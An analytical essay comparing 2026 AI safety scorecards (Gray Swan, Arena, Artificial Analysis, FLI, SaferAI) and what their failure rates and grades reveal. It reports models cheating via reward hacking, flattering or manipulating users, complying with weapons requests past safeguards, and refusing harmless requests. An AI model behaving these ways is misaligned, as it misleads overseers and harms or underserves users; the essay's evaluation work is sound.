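Document reviews can't show how a model behaves. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that gives failure rates on 17 sets of tests but no overall score. Two of the sets measure how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. Another measures the share of runs in which a model cheats to complete a task, known as reward hacking, averaged over 25 scenarios.

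| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

A failure rate is on a ratio scale, so it is correct to say that Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra in these scenarios. Rates vary widely across the models, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A five-level scale would have lost most of the information about how much the models differ.

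Gemini 4 Neon's 8% rate is still an average, so the model could be cheating now and then in every scenario, or every time in two of the 25 and never in the rest. The second pattern would probably be easier to fix, and it would matter more to a customer whose work resembled one of those two scenarios.

The result also depends on what the tester counts as one failure. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) describes how Arena, an AI evaluation company, ranked 15 models whose weights anyone can download. Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and ran each one five times per model in an isolated environment. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, but they complied at least once in five runs with 28.8% of the requests.

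If the five runs had been independent, a 15% rate would have become 56%. The gap suggests that some requests succeed repeatedly while others almost never do. The rate for the most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, also rose less than independence would imply, from 44.2% to 68.3% rather than to 95%. The earlier calculations for persistent attackers assumed independent attempts, so they would overstate the danger from someone who repeats the same request. An attacker who rewrites the request each time might succeed more often.

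FAR.AI's leaderboard, announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), scores safeguards by estimating how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to defeat them.

### A safety score that includes helpfulness

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, because a model could get a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything. The company, which tests AI models independently, calculates the two rates from five sets of tests and takes a mean that gives the refusal rate more weight.

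The ranking of two models can depend on how much more weight a score gives to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. Suppose model X refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 90% and answers 98%. If refusals count twice as much as answers, X scores 89.3 and Y scores 92.7. If they count four times as much, X scores 93.2 and Y scores 91.6.

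Neither total measures risk. Y answers ten times as many harmful requests as X, yet it scores higher under the first weighting because it is much more useful. A company choosing a customer service assistant may want that. Somebody worried about weapons would need the refusal rate on its own, and a developer would need both rates to know whether to make its model stricter or more permissive.

Artificial Analysis limits the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right response often depends on judgement or context. This makes the tests easier to mark, but a buyer can't judge the omitted risks from a high score. The choice of harms also reflects what industry partners considered most important.

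The company tests proprietary models through the developers' own services and tests downloadable models without any added safety filters. Testing without filters is realistic for an attacker, who can leave them off a downloaded model. A business that runs such a model behind its own filters may face less risk than the score implies.

### Which score says what to fix?

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave one grade per domain, chose their own weights, and kept their individual grades confidential. A developer that received a D+ for Existential Safety would therefore know it had a problem there, but not which of the domain's four indicators caused it. The developer would learn more from the written recommendations, which the institute presents as ways to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort".

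One specific recommendation from the reviewers was that OpenAI assess the risks of using a new model internally before its staff use it widely. OpenAI had told the institute that it completed some external testing only after a period of broad internal use. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in the month the index appeared, during testing rather than ordinary internal use. The recommendation still concerned roughly the right weakness, while OpenAI's grade for Risk Assessment was the best in the industry.

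OpenAI was also the only company to disclose how its external testing related to internal use. Other companies may have had the same gap but disclosed nothing about it for reviewers to quote. The grading does reward some kinds of openness, since one of the ten Information Sharing indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could improve on either without making any existing model safer.

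SaferAI offers far more detail, giving a score, quotations, reasons and a suggested improvement for every company on every criterion, 780 assessments in all. It also finds that the median company trails the best existing commitments by 55 percentage points in governance and 22 in risk analysis. Closing the governance gap would add about 14 points to the median company's overall score, and closing the risk analysis gap would add about 5.5, so a company that wanted a better score would start with governance.

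Adopting the necessary commitments might be the right place to start, since other companies have already written them and they should be easy to copy. But the calculation gives only the gain in marks, and SaferAI only assumes that better frameworks reduce risk. Replacing "we may" with "we will" throughout a document could raise the score in an afternoon, but it would reduce risk only if the company then behaved differently.

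Developers learn more about what their models do from failure rates, but they can't decide which failure to fix first from the rates alone, which don't measure how much damage each failure does or what a fix would cost. Gray Swan's results for Gemini 4 Hydrogen include failure rates of 18.6% for reward hacking, 17.0% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% for dark patterns (manipulating users). Dark patterns have the highest rate of the three but aren't necessarily the most urgent problem.

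Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. This makes the results harder to act on, because a developer can see that its model failed without seeing the question. However, Arena's results show that models that began by using a tool complied with dangerous requests 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in words. This doesn't prove that acting first causes the compliance, but a developer could test that by making its model assess a request before using any tools, then running the same tests again.

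### Do grades change what companies do?

The publishers can fairly say that they don't intend their grades and rankings to set anyone's budget. The Future of Life Institute wants to make safety practices visible and comparable, so that reputational pressure counteracts the commercial pressure to cut corners. SaferAI adds that when one company makes a commitment, its rivals find it harder to call the same commitment impractical. Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis both want to help customers choose between models, which often requires only a comparison.

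A simple grade has advantages for these purposes because a newspaper can print it and a job applicant can remember it. A distribution of expected losses would probably get less attention, even if it were more accurate.

It is unclear whether the pressure works. Of the eight companies that the institute graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, seven scored lower the second time. The new indicators and the change of panel may explain some of the drop, and reviewers may also have expected more as the models became more dangerous. But the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Axios made this retreat its headline in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI did not answer the institute's survey for the July 2026 edition, though it had for every earlier one.

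SaferAI, too, found that some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out.

Meta is the best candidate for a company that improved its safety practices because of the index. It rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework and running more safety tests. However, the reviewers also noticed a change of attitude after a leadership reshuffle, and the institute links the fuller frameworks at several companies to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States. The reshuffle or the deadlines could explain Meta's improvement without the index.

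The people behind the index don't seem to think grades are enough. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan that the race will end well only with binding safety standards for everyone. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence collection, expects companies to keep taking back their promises.

Without a comparison group, the falling scores can't show that grading failed, because companies might have retreated even further if nobody had graded them. Researchers could learn more by comparing practices before and after the institute started to grade them. The two indicators it added in 2026, on military use and on the handling of major incidents, would be a good place to start. Public records on both go back several years, so researchers could compare any change after July 2026 with the trend at companies that the institute doesn't grade.
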